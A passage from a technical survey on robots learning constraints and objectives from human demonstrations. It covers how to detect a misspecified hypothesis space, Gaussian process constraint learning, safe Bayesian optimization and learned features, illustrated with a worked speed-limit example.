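A check is too lenient if it uses the same demonstrations the learner fitted its model to. The extreme case is a speed limit set to the highest demonstrated speed, because every demonstration satisfies it. The usual remedy is to fit the model to some of the demonstrations and test it on the rest.

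A random split can miss a poor fit, though. Suppose the learner uses a more flexible model, which can learn from the first half of the trips that 80% are below 30 km/h. The second half has the same mix of weather, so the model predicts it well even though it doesn't capture that the limit changes in the rain.

It is better to split the data by a variable that may be related to the missing feature, such as season, city or driver. If 10% of summer trips and 70% of winter trips are wet, the flexible model fitted to the summer trips predicts that 64% of trips are below 30, but the share in winter is 88%. With 100 winter trips, that is 5 standard deviations above the prediction.

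A failed check doesn't identify what caused the failure. A surplus of slow trips could come from a limit that depends on the weather, a driver who prefers to go slowly, or traffic.

### Situational confidence

Some researchers build the test into the inference itself. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this for robots that learn objectives, meaning what a person wants, as opposed to constraints. They describe an objective by a cost, which is a weighted sum of features of the trajectory, and use the same kind of likelihood as the constraint learners:

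P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(−β × θ·Φ(ξ)) / (the sum of the same expression over all trajectories)

Φ(ξ) lists the features of trajectory ξ, the weights θ describe how much the person minds each one, and β has the same role as before.

Most methods fix β beforehand, but Bobu and colleagues infer θ and β together. If some θ explains the demonstration, the posterior is highest at that θ and a high β. If the person cared about something that isn't among the features, the demonstration looks wasteful under every θ, and the posterior shifts towards low values of β, which make wasteful behaviour more probable. They call β the robot's situational confidence. A robot can report that no θ fits when the most probable β is below some threshold for every θ.

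This works only if β has a fixed scale. Weights of (2, 0) with β = 1 give the same probabilities as weights of (1, 0) with β = 2, so a high β would mean nothing if the weight vector could have any length. The researchers therefore allow only weight vectors of length 1.

Their main example is a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot's model has three features: the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table, and its closeness to the laptop. The researchers tried 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Summing over all trajectories is infeasible, so they used a sample of 1,500, each optimal for some random weights, and they admit that they can't justify this choice theoretically.

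They began with three single demonstrations. For a simulated perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the posterior peaked at the right weights and the highest β. For a person's less tidy demonstration of the same thing, it peaked at the right weights with a lower β. The third demonstration was also perfect, but it kept the cup away from the person's body, which the robot has no feature for. The posterior then spread almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

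### What happened when people's demonstrations were pooled

The researchers then collected demonstrations from 12 people in each of four situations and computed the posterior both for single demonstrations and for all 12 together.

| Instruction | Robot has the feature? | Single demonstrations | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Right weights and high β for 10 of 12 people | Right weights, but β peaks at about 1 |
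| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for all weights | Even more probability on the lowest β |
| The same, from another starting position | No, but some paths also avoided the laptop | High β on "avoid the laptop" for those paths, low β for the others | Low β, though slightly higher for "avoid the laptop" |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several weightings favoured, no clear peak | Right weights, reasonably high β |

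In the laptop case, the best single demonstration gave a peak at β = 100, so pooling the demonstrations reduced the robot's confidence by a factor of 100, although the robot was right. Bobu and colleagues attribute the drop to two people who came too close to the laptop.

Two demonstrations with a low β can be enough to make the shared β low. If the cost is roughly quadratic near its minimum, the best-fitting β for one demonstration is inversely proportional to its excess cost, meaning how much more it costs than the best possible trajectory. The best single β for all the demonstrations is inversely proportional to their average excess cost, so it is the harmonic mean of the individual values. Ten demonstrations with β = 100 and two with β = 0.2 would give 12 / (10/100 + 2/0.2), or about 1.2.

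A modest pooled β can mean that two people were careless or that everyone was following a rule the robot can't represent. The individual values are more informative, since carelessness would produce many high values and a few low ones. But the third situation also produced a mixture, so even that pattern is ambiguous.

The third situation is the most worrying of the four. The people who happened to avoid the laptop were thinking about their own clothes, but the robot became confident of an objective that none of them had. A known feature that correlates with the missing one can hide the problem completely. Variety among the demonstrators helped, because the second cluster of paths ignored the laptop and reduced the pooled confidence. That cluster would not have existed if everyone had started where the two features coincide.

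*Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020), a short summary of the work, gives a more favorable account. It reports that the pooled posterior converged to a highly confident and correct hypothesis when the robot had the feature, and that β was always low when it didn't. The drop from 100 to 1 and the correlated laptop don't fit that description well.

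### Learning from a push

People also teach robots by pushing them during a task. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) first worked out situational confidence for this case. In the paper's example, a woman pushes a robot arm away from her body, which also brings it closer to the table. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants the arm lower.

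Joint inference over θ and β is too slow while the arm is moving, so they estimate β first, from how efficient the push was. In the notation of the 2020 paper, the estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push, measured as k torques on the arm's joints, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and λ is the weight that people are assumed to put on their own effort. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1 and ‖u‖² = 10. If she pushed almost straight down and ‖u*‖² is 9, β̂ is 3.5. If she pushed mostly sideways, so that a much gentler downward push with ‖u*‖² = 1 would have changed the distance to the table by the same amount, β̂ is about 0.4, and she was probably not trying to change that distance.

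The robot then converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, and scales its learning accordingly:

new θ = old θ − α × w × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

The step size is α, and w lies between 0 and 1. If w = 1, this is the ordinary update. If w = 0, the robot yields to the push but learns nothing from it.

To calibrate w, the researchers recorded single pushes from 12 people, who corrected the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. They then computed β̂ with the robot given different subsets of these features, so they knew whether its features could explain each push. β̂ was close to zero for the unexplained pushes and significantly higher for the explained ones (p = 0.0017). The unexplained pushes still noticeably changed the values of the features the robot did have, so an ordinary learner learns the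 wrong thing from them.

A user study with another 12 people compared this method with the ordinary update on four tasks. The robot carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. Its model included the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Each participant did every task with both methods, in random order, without knowing how the methods worked. Before each task, the researchers showed participants the wrong path and the desired one so that everyone taught the same objective.

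One outcome was regret, the difference between the features of the desired path and those of the actual one. Regret was significantly lower with estimated confidence when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001), but there was no detectable difference when it had the feature (p = 0.9991). The second outcome was how far the weights moved during learning. They moved significantly less with estimated confidence when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025), but again there was no detectable difference when it was present (p = 0.16).

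In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood it did not differ significantly between methods. The paper reports p = 0.0046 for the difference in unintended learning, although the F-value and degrees of freedom printed beside it imply a p-value of about 0.02.

These results support the method, but twelve people, most of them with technical backgrounds, are too few to show that it does no harm when the robot has the right features. The researchers also needed labelled examples of unexplained pushes, which they got by removing features they knew about. They report that the robot learns from everything if the assumed spread of the feature changes caused by unexplained pushes is set much too high or much too low, and that they couldn't yet calibrate this setting automatically.

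### From objectives to constraints

The same idea applies to constraint learners. If the reward is known and the constraint is hard, β needs no unit-length rule because the reward already has a fixed scale. The learner infers the constraint and β together, and a surprisingly low β suggests that no candidate explains the demonstrators' behavior.

In the bridge example, where the experts' true β is 1, suppose the learner can only choose between banning the short bridge and allowing it. Some experts cross it on days without a lion, which would be impossible under a ban, so the learner rules out the ban. If the lion is there on 45% of days, 60% of crossings use the long bridge, even though it is worth less. If the short bridge is allowed, any positive β predicts that fewer than half of crossings use the long bridge, so the best fit is β = 0. This would mean that the experts choose at random,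 which is a reason to doubt that either candidate is right.

If the lion is there on only 10% of days, 34% of crossings use the long bridge, and the best fit is β = 0.65. That looks like the behavior of ordinary, slightly careless people, but the candidates are as wrong as before and the rule they miss is just as dangerous.

A soft penalty brings back the scale problem. The learner can fit the 60% equally well with β = 1 and a penalty of 1.4 or with β = 100 and a penalty of 1.004, so it can report very high confidence in a penalty that is wrong every day. To prevent this, the designer has to estimate β from choices the penalty can't affect, such as those on roads without bridges.

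Estimating β separately for each demonstration also helps. Suppose a driver wants to arrive early and always drives 1 km/h below the limit, which is 50 on dry roads and 30 on wet ones. The learner assumes the limit is always 50 and models the density of speeds x as proportional to exp(βx) up to that limit. A dry trip at 49 then gives β ≈ 1, and a wet trip at 29 gives β ≈ 0.02. If half the trips are wet, pooling them all gives β ≈ 0.09, which could be mistaken for one driver who chooses speeds carelessly. The separate estimates form two clusters that differ by a factor of 50, and a designer who compared the trips in each would soon notice the difference in weather.

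Situational confidence detects a poor fit by a drop in β, so it cannot detect one for the original driver, who chose evenly among the permitted speeds and whose β is therefore already 0. A posterior predictive check on the same 100 trips does detect the poor fit, with a discrepancy of 4 standard deviations.

### When no candidate satisfies the conditions

A likelihood learner almost always returns a constraint, since a speed limit high enough to permit every recorded trip always has a positive likelihood. Learners that rely on the demonstrator's optimality can fail to return one, as the method of Chou, Ozay and Berenson does if the driver always drives at the limit. If the cost is known and the demonstrator is near-optimal, this failure means that the true constraint is not in the candidate class.

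Feasibility proves much less. On the tiled floor, one rectangle satisfied every condition after two demonstrations, and 24 of its guarantees were wrong.

Methods based on the KKT conditions have a graded version of this test. The conditions require the pull of the cost and the push of the constraints to cancel, and the residual is whatever remains. Suppose the driver gains 1 unit for every extra km/h. On a dry trip at the learned limit of 50 km/h, the limit pushes back with 1 unit, so the residual is 0. On a wet trip at 30 km/h, the limit is 20 km/h away and can't push back, so the residual is 1. The average residual therefore equals the share of wet trips. The method of Zhang, Chou and Chiu searches for the constraint that comes closest to satisfying the conditions, so it would still return 50, and the designer would have to check the residual to see how bad the fit was.

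Real demonstrators never satisfy the conditions exactly, so the designer also needs to know how large a residual to expect. One way to estimate this is a posterior predictive check, which simulates demonstrations from the fitted model with realistic noise and compares their residuals with the observed one. An unusually large residual can have causes other than a missing constraint. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the four-legged robot fitted the conditions relatively badly even though the candidates included the true rule.

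A similar quantity appears in the reverse problem, where the constraints are known and the reward is not. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) explicitly assumes realizability, meaning that the expert is optimal for some reward in the class. Its method searches for the reward under which the expert's behaviour falls least short of the optimum. If the assumption holds, this shortfall is zero. If it fails, the method still returns a reward, but some shortfall remains. That shortfall could serve as a warning, provided there are enough demonstrations to distinguish it from sampling error.

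Slack variables can suppress these warnings by letting the solver set aside the driver's wet trips, but the number of trips set aside is still informative. Suppose drivers on roads with known limits carelessly go slower than necessary on about 5% of trips. In 200 trips, the solver should then have to set aside about 10, give or take 3. If a tenth of the trips are wet, it has to set aside all 20 of those and about 9 others, which is 6 standard deviations too many. If only 2% are wet, the total is about 14, well within the normal range for carelessness. A designer who uses slack without estimating the usual rate of carelessness can't tell these cases apart.

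### What the tests miss

When no candidate constraint fits, all of these tests can mistake the misfit for noise in human behavior. Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work, and their method also can't tell a wrong set of hypotheses from a wrong model of how people choose. They expect more data, and more varied data, to help, since a wrong hypothesis will rarely explain many different demonstrations, but they don't say how much data is enough.

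More data stops helping as the class becomes more flexible. Suppose the learner of the speed limit can also infer that the driver prefers low speeds, so that the density of speeds decreases exponentially up to the limit. Fitted to the half-wet trips, this model predicts that 74% are below 30 km/h. After 100 trips, the recorded 80% is only about 1.4 standard deviations too high, compared with 4 under the earlier model. The learned limit is still 50 km/h.

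If the reward is fully flexible, a test of fit can't show that the true constraint is missing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that every policy that gives all actions some probability is exactly what a maximum-entropy agent would do for some reward, such as the logarithm of the policy. For the driver, a bonus of 0.98 for any speed below 30 reproduces the recorded mix of speeds exactly, so every check on speeds alone will pass however many trips there are. The paper distinguishes statistical misspecification, where the learner's functions can't represent the observed behaviour, from behavioural misspecification, where people don't decide in the way the model assumes. The first produces a misfit, but the second need not, because some reward always fits.

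A learned reward can hide a missing constraint in the same way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under mild conditions, an agent with a cumulative constraint behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with a suitably sized penalty added to its reward. A learner that leaves out the constraint but can represent the penalty therefore fits the demonstrations perfectly. The omission shows only when the dynamics or the constraints change, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that the modified reward may not be valid then.

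Recent theory mostly bounds the damage from misspecification and offers fewer ways to detect it. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows for an expert policy that the learner cannot represent, but assumes that the true reward is in the learner's reward class. The error bounds in the regression paper apply within the maximum-entropy model. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A designer who uses any of these results still needs to check separately that the features are the right ones.

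No test can check a constraint that no demonstration comes near, such as the ban on the wet tile at (15, 5), because the recordings look the same with or without it. Villin and colleagues similarly note that a change in the reward at states the dynamics make unreachable cannot be detected from any number of trajectories.

How often demonstrators would enter a forbidden region if it were allowed limits how well any test can detect the ban. Suppose each demonstrator would enter it with probability 1 in 10,000 if it were allowed, and nobody enters it in 1,000 demonstrations. The ban makes those demonstrations at most 1.1 times as probable as they would be without it. Any test with a 5% false alarm rate can therefore detect a real ban at most 5.5% of the time.

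## Larger constraint classes and learned features

If a test shows that no candidate fits, the designer can enlarge the class by allowing more kinds of functions of the quantities the learner already measures, or by measuring something new. Either change adds new assumptions. The driver's learner, which records only speed, needs a new measurement, but a robot that has to fly around a tree may know its position exactly and need only a shape that fits the tree better than a few boxes do.

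### Finding the boundary before choosing a shape

*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) learns constraints without fixing their shape in advance. It describes the constraint by an unknown function g of, for example, the robot's position. The robot may go wherever g is zero or negative, with the boundary at g = 0. The method uses the KKT conditions, so it assumes a known cost and locally optimal demonstrations. Unlike the box method, it locates the boundary before choosing how to represent it.

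For each time step of each demonstration, the algorithm leaves out the unknown constraint and checks whether the known ones, such as the robot's dynamics and control limits, can balance the gradient of the cost. If they can't, the path must be on the unknown constraint's boundary at that step, so g = 0 there. The earlier hiker's path bends around a patch of forbidden ground. The known constraints balance the gradient on the straight stretches but not on the bend, so the bend must follow the patch's boundary, whatever the patch's shape.

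Under the method's assumptions, every point the check finds is on the boundary, but the check can miss some of the boundary. If the patch has a straight edge and the hiker wants to walk along it anyway, the path would be the same without the patch, so the check misses that edge.

The algorithm then recovers the direction of the boundary. A constraint pushes along the gradient of g, at right angles to the boundary, and the push has to cancel the unbalanced pull. This gives the direction of the gradient but not its size, since a steep g with a weak push has the same effect as a shallow g with a strong one. But a car may have to brake or turn before it reaches the boundary, and several directions may then balance the pull. The algorithm therefore searches for a second valid direction, at right angles or opposite to the first, and keeps only the points where it finds none.

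A Gaussian process turns these points into a constraint that covers the whole space. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The designer chooses a kernel, which sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated. The correlation usually weakens with distance. Conditioning the process on the known zeros and gradients gives a mean and standard deviation for g everywhere. The standard deviation is small near the known points and grows with distance. Training adjusts the kernel's parameters to fit the data and penalises any result under which a demonstrated state is not clearly safe.

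To plan, the algorithm grows a tree of possible paths. For each path, it computes the probability that g is zero or negative at every state, and drops the path if that probability is below, say, 90%. This joint probability depends on how correlated the values of g are across states. If a path has 20 states and each is safe with probability 99%, the whole path is safe with probability 82% if the values are independent and 99% if they are perfectly correlated.

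### Accuracy against boxes and a neural network

Chou and colleagues compared their method with the box method and with a neural network fitted to the same boundary points and gradients. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of states wrongly marked safe, then the percentage wrongly marked unsafe. In the third column, a state counts as safe only if g is at least two standard deviations below zero.

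| Task | Gaussian process | With a margin of 2 standard deviations | Boxes | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a hollow cup, 4 demonstrations | 0.004 / 0.02 | 0 / 3.5 | 22.6 / 5.3 | 52.7 / 0 |
| Car avoiding high ground, 9 demonstrations | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.07 / 64.8 | 5.9 / 0.1 | 15.6 / 0 |
| Quadrotor and two boxes, 24 demonstrations | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 86.6 | 0 / 0 | 10.9 / 0 |
| Quadrotor and a tree, 25 demonstrations | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.004 / 31.4 | 14.9 / 0.2 | 23.4 / 0 |
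| Three-joint arm, 50 demonstrations | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.01 / 70.6 | 17.2 / 0.8 | 15.0 / 0.2 |

The box method was exact when the obstacles were two boxes and the researchers had specified this. In the other tasks it wrongly marked 6% to 23% of states as safe, even though it ran for up to six hours. The Gaussian process was far more accurate on those tasks, and many of its errors were deep inside obstacles, where no demonstrator can go.

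The margin almost eliminates the dangerous errors, but in three of the five tasks it also marks more than 60% of states as unsafe when they aren't. Allowing a spare rectangle on the tiled floor likewise made the learner more cautious, because it could then guarantee that a tile was safe only if demonstrators had stepped on it. Chou and colleagues note that caution far from the data can be desirable, but they also list it as a limitation, because plans stay close to the demonstrations unless the method has boundary points throughout the space.

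With a required safety of 90%, all five plans shown for the car and all six shown for the quadrotor near the tree respected the true constraint. The chance that all eleven would be safe is 31% if each plan is safe with probability 90%, and 9% if that probability is 80%, so this is only weak evidence that the stated probability is right.

### What the safety probability assumes

The calculation assumes that the true constraint is a random draw from the Gaussian process with the chosen kernel. A plan rated 90% safe is safe under 90% of the functions drawn from the process given the data. That percentage applies to a real obstacle only if real obstacles vary over space as the kernel describes.

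Suppose a demonstration touches an obstacle at one point, and the learner wants to know whether a place at distance d on the free side is forbidden. Let the kernel give g a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of exp(−d²/2ℓ²) between two points, where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly g can change. If g falls away from the contact point with slope s, then at distance d it has

mean = −s × d × exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

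variance = 1 − (1 + d²/ℓ²) × exp(−d²/ℓ²)

With s = 1 per metre, the probability that a place 1 metre away is forbidden is about 3 in 100 million if the length scale is 2 metres, and 44% if it is half a metre. If the room contains many small objects, a robot that uses the longer scale will eventually hit one that it considered almost certainly absent. The probability also depends on the slope s, whose true size the KKT conditions can't determine. With the shorter length scale, raising s to 5 per metre lowers the probability from 44% to 24%.

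Fitting the length scale to the data helps only partly, because the data come from the edges of obstacles that demonstrators touched and contain little information about the size of obstacles elsewhere. The kernel was also unsuitable for the two-box task. It favours smooth functions, but the gradient of a box constraint jumps at the edges, and the fitted function rippled around them. The unadjusted process wrongly marked a larger share of states as safe in this task than in any other.

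### Evidence from safe Bayesian optimization

Research on safe Bayesian optimization has examined wrong kernels more closely. These methods tune something by trial and error, such as a robot's controller, without ever testing a setting whose score falls below a safety threshold. SafeOpt, a popular algorithm of this kind, starts from settings known to be safe and uses a Gaussian process to decide which others it may try. Its guarantee doesn't require the true function f to be a random draw. Instead it uses a bound that holds at all settings and times with probability 1 − δ:

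|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β × σ(x), where β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln[det(I + K/λ)/δ])

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from the Gaussian process, R describes the size of the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the fit, I is the identity matrix, and K contains the kernel's value for each pair of tested settings. ‖f‖ is the norm of f in the kernel's function space, which consists of weighted sums of the kernel and the limits of such sums. Functions that vary more sharply have a larger norm. The bound therefore holds only if f belongs to this space, and the designer has to know an upper limit on ‖f‖.

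Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that such a limit on the norm is very hard to derive from ordinary prior knowledge. To their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had instead used a rule of thumb for β, which voids the guarantee. They restored the proper bound, but it still needs the norm. The follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), cites experiments in which an invalid limit on the norm led to significant safety violations. It concludes that nobody can at present ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on this limit.

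Setting the norm limit too high makes the algorithm overly cautious, and setting it too low can make it unsafe. Estimating the norm from the data is risky because the fitted function tends to have a smaller norm than the true one, so the estimate tends to be too low. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents a method that deliberately overestimates the norm, with a proof of safety. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm from data, but it still assumes that the true function belongs to the kernel's space, and a function outside that space has no finite norm to estimate.

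A wrong kernel does not always cause constraint violations. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) reports that a SafeOpt variant had no violations in simulations with 100 runs per experiment, but adds that this result depends on the kernel and its parameters. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, reports that many researchers fix these parameters in advance because wrong values have caused violations. It adds that it is often unclear how to choose them for an unknown function.

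Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing the norm with a limit L on how fast f can change. For example, if L = 2 per unit and a tested setting scored 5 against a safety threshold of 0, with negligible measurement noise, every setting within 2.5 units of it is safe, whatever the kernel. Engineers may find L easier to judge than a norm, but they can still get it wrong.

Safe Bayesian optimization also measures the safety score after each trial, so a designer can notice violations. A learner of constraints from demonstrations lacks this feedback. The driver's recordings contain no violations, and a Gaussian process fitted to them gives no warning when the kernel is wrong.

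All of these assumptions concern how a constraint varies over the learner's inputs, so correct assumptions don't help the driver's learner, which is missing an input. Suppose the driver always drives at the limit and the recordings include only cruising speeds. The tightness check then finds boundary points at 30 and 50 km/h, with g increasing at both. A smooth curve that rises through zero at 30 and again at 50 has to fall through zero somewhere in between, and by symmetry the fitted mean does so at 40. The learned constraint therefore forbids 35 km/h and allows 45 on every road. A single speed limit would have been simple enough for the designer to notice that the two boundary points conflict.

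### Neural constraint functions

Chou and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian processes scale poorly to constraints with many inputs. Neural networks are the usual alternative, but they need more data. The network in their comparison had only about a hundred boundary points, while the related work they cite used about 1,000 to 100,000 points to fit surfaces with networks.

Networks trained on the maximum-entropy likelihood avoid boundary points, but they have problems of their own. As described earlier, such a network gives each step a score φ between 0 and 1, and the learner multiplies the scores along a trajectory. Papadopoulos and Vouros point out two consequences:

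- The product can be too strict. If each of 1,000 steps has a score of 0.99, the trajectory's score is about 0.00004.
- The product can also be too lenient towards rewarding steps. A trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward times the product of its scores. A step with a score of 0.5, about which the network is undecided, therefore costs the same as losing 0.69 units of reward. If it earns more than that, the trajectory becomes more probable despite the doubt.

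Their own method, SafeQIL, learns a value for each step instead of multiplying scores. The value combines expected reward with an assessment of whether the states are safe, and SafeQIL tries to keep the values of steps outside the demonstrations below those of similar demonstrated steps. A network assesses safety by estimating how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrations. The method therefore assumes that states resembling the demonstrated ones are safe. Without a weather input, it would accept 45 km/h in the rain.

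A network can also represent uncertainty about its scores. Liu and colleagues replace the single score with a Beta distribution for each state and action, and the network outputs its two parameters. Training balances the fit to the demonstrations against the distance from a prior Beta distribution that the designer chooses. Where the demonstrations contain little information, the prior and the network's inductive biases determine the result. The designer no longer has to guess the number of boxes, but has to judge whether the prior and these biases are reasonable, which is harder to picture.

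### A number of constraints that grows with the data

A task can have different constraints at different stages. A robot can hold a clamp at any angle while carrying it to a pipe, but has to keep it aligned while sliding it along the pipe. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy et al., 2020) divides one demonstration into subtasks, each with its own goal and constraints, and infers the number of subtasks from the data.

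They use a Dirichlet process prior, which always leaves some probability for a new subtask. Suppose n − 1 steps already have a subtask. Before the algorithm considers how well each subtask explains the next step, that step joins a subtask that has m steps with probability m/(n − 1 + η) and starts a new one with probability η/(n − 1 + η). After 100 steps, a new subtask has a prior probability of 9% if η = 10 and 0.001% if η = 0.001.

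Each basic constraint keeps one feature within ζ of its average in the subtask. To limit the search, Park and colleagues allow each subtask either all the basic constraints whose features stay consistent or none. They tested the method by demonstrating the clamp task once on a straight pipe and trying 100 starting positions on each of four pipes. The table shows the number of successes. Where a method has two values, they are for η = 0.001 and η = 10.

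| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Reward learned by maximum entropy | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Subgoals without constraints | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Subgoals with constraints | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 97, 98 | 95, 98 |

The constraints mattered because "stay aligned with the pipe" applies to a pipe of any shape, while a list of points to reach describes only the original pipe. The method is also insensitive to η here, though it finds two subgoals with the smaller value and eight with the larger.

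The method can add constraints, but only using five features that the researchers supplied: progress along the pipe, distance from it, alignment with its centre, relative orientation and collision. If the demonstrator had also avoided heating the clamp, the method could not have found that rule, however many subtasks it added. It also treats consistency as a sign of a constraint, so with a single demonstration it can infer a rule from what is only the demonstrator's habit.

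### Several kinds of demonstrators

Qiao and colleagues allow different types of demonstrators to have different constraints. The trajectories have no type labels, so the algorithm estimates how often each type visits each state and action, then assigns each trajectory to the type that makes it most probable. It learns a separate constraint network for each type, trains an agent under each constraint, updates the estimates and repeats.

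They justify the sorting with a theorem that each distribution over states and actions belongs to exactly one policy, so the types have to behave differently. The designer must specify the number of types, and the algorithm attributes the differences between them to constraints.

In four simulated robot tasks, half of the robots had to stay on one side of a line, and the other half had to stay beyond another line in the opposite direction. A method that learned a single constraint broke the rule for at least one type of robot in most or all runs of every task. With the half-cheetah, it violated the constraints in 100% of runs for one type and 50% for the other. Qiao and colleagues' method had no violations with the half-cheetah or the ant, but it broke the constraints in 25% to 55% of runs with the swimmer and the walker. It recovered when the researchers deliberately mislabeled 20% of the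 trajectories in the first round.

The researchers also tried the method on driving recordings from German motorways, with minimum gaps between cars of 20 and 40 metres. The agents for the 20-metre gap always kept more than 20 metres, and those for the 40-metre gap mostly kept more than 40. The researchers call these results preliminary.

### Two speed limits without weather

A designer can apply the same idea to the driver's recordings by allowing two regimes, each with its own speed limit and an unknown share of the trips. Given enough trips, the learner finds limits of 30 and 50 km/h and the share of wet trips. This improves on the single limit, although the learner still does not identify what distinguishes the regimes.

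If half the trips are wet, the new learner gives a 50% probability that 45 km/h is illegal on the next trip, whereas the old single-limit learner gave zero. An agent that requires a low violation probability will now drive at no more than 30 km/h on every trip. This makes the intersection of the two rules available again, which the single-limit learner had excluded because of the dry trips. The drawback is that the agent also drives slowly on dry roads.

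The learner can't determine which regime applies before it drives, and it can't reliably sort past trips by regime either. A recorded trip at 45 km/h was certainly dry, but a trip at 20 km/h was wet with probability (1/30) / (1/30 + 1/50), or 62.5%. If the algorithm assigns each trip to its most probable regime, it puts every trip below 30 km/h in the wet group, although more than a third of them were dry. The dry group then contains only speeds between 30 and 50 km/h, and a flexible network could learn that driving below 30 km/h is forbidden in that group.

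The lack of labels matters less with trucks and cars, because the designer knows whether the agent is a truck and can guess whether a group that keeps a 40-metre gap is the trucks or the cars. Weather changes from trip to trip, so the agent needs to observe it.

Learning the extra regime also takes more trips. If half the trips are wet, each trip multiplies the likelihood ratio between the correct two-limit model and a single limit of 50 by e^0.0915 on average, which gives about 9,000 to 1 after 100 trips. If only a tenth are wet, the ratio is 1.4 after 100 trips and about 29 after 1,000. These figures leave out the penalty for fitting the additional limit and the share of wet trips.

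Even with unlimited trips, a single limit of 50 combined with a preference for speeds below 30 would fit equally well, as the tests of fit showed. Qiao and colleagues' method would still report two limits.

### Asking a person for the missing feature

A robot that detects a poor fit can ask for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) builds on the situational confidence β described earlier. When a person pushes the robot, it estimates β for the push. If β is above a threshold, the robot updates the weights on its existing features. Otherwise, it asks the person to teach it a new feature.

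The person does this with feature traces. To teach "close to the laptop", they place the robot's hand above the laptop and lead it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeat this from other heights and in other directions. Along each trace the feature's value should only decrease. A neural network φ learns the feature from pairs of states, using the model

P(state s has more of the feature than state s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

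The model allows for occasional human mistakes. Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher value than every later one, so a trace of 11 states yields 55 comparisons. The algorithm also trains the network to give all traces about the same starting value and about the same ending value. Ten traces give 640 comparisons in total and take a few minutes of guiding the arm. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, uses the original push to update the weights, and plans again.

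Bobu and colleagues taught a seven-jointed robot arm six features, including keeping a cup upright and giving a person more space in front than at the sides. They report that the method needed less human input than learning a reward directly from demonstrations, and that the learned rewards generalised better. They also ran a user study in simulation. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that the person can teach the features one at a time before giving any demonstrations, instead of waiting for the robot to detect a missing feature.

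The method is for rewards, but a constraint learner could use a taught feature in the same way, for example by fitting the smallest permitted distance from the laptop. Three conditions would still have to hold:

- The robot has to notice the gap. It won't if a known feature happens to explain the push, as with the people who avoided the laptop while thinking of their clothes.
- Someone has to know what is missing. This is a fair assumption about a person who has just corrected the robot, but nobody may remember why a driver slowed down in a recording from last year.
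- The robot's sensors have to capture the feature. The distance to the laptop follows from the 27 numbers that describe the arm and the objects, whereas a record of speeds contains nothing from which a network could compute wetness.

Even with the right sensors, the researchers found it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together, because some inputs were correlated by accident. They therefore used only positions for some features and only orientations for others. If a designer chooses the wrong inputs, the feature again cannot be learned.

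### What more flexibility costs

If the recordings include whether the road was wet, the learner can fit one limit for each condition. Suppose again that the highest recorded speeds are exactly 30 and 50 km/h. After 100 trips, half of them wet, the 95% intervals are 30 to 31.9 on wet roads and 50 to 53.2 on dry ones. After 1,000 trips they are 30 to 30.2 and 50 to 50.3. The dry interval is about twice as wide as with a single limit because only half of the trips are on dry roads, but both intervals now contain the true limit for their condition.

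Constraints in rare conditions stay uncertain for longer. If 1% of trips are wet, 1,000 trips include about ten wet ones, and the wet interval runs from 30 to 41.8. This uncertainty is useful because a cautious agent will drive at 30 until it has more data.

The amount of data needed rises quickly if the designer adds every condition that might matter. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness and school hours, produce 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 trips provide less than one trip per combination on average. The designer could assume that each condition lowers the limit by a fixed amount, which reduces the 1,024 limits to 11 numbers. But that is another assumption about the form of the constraint, and it is wrong if, for example, rain matters only on motorways.

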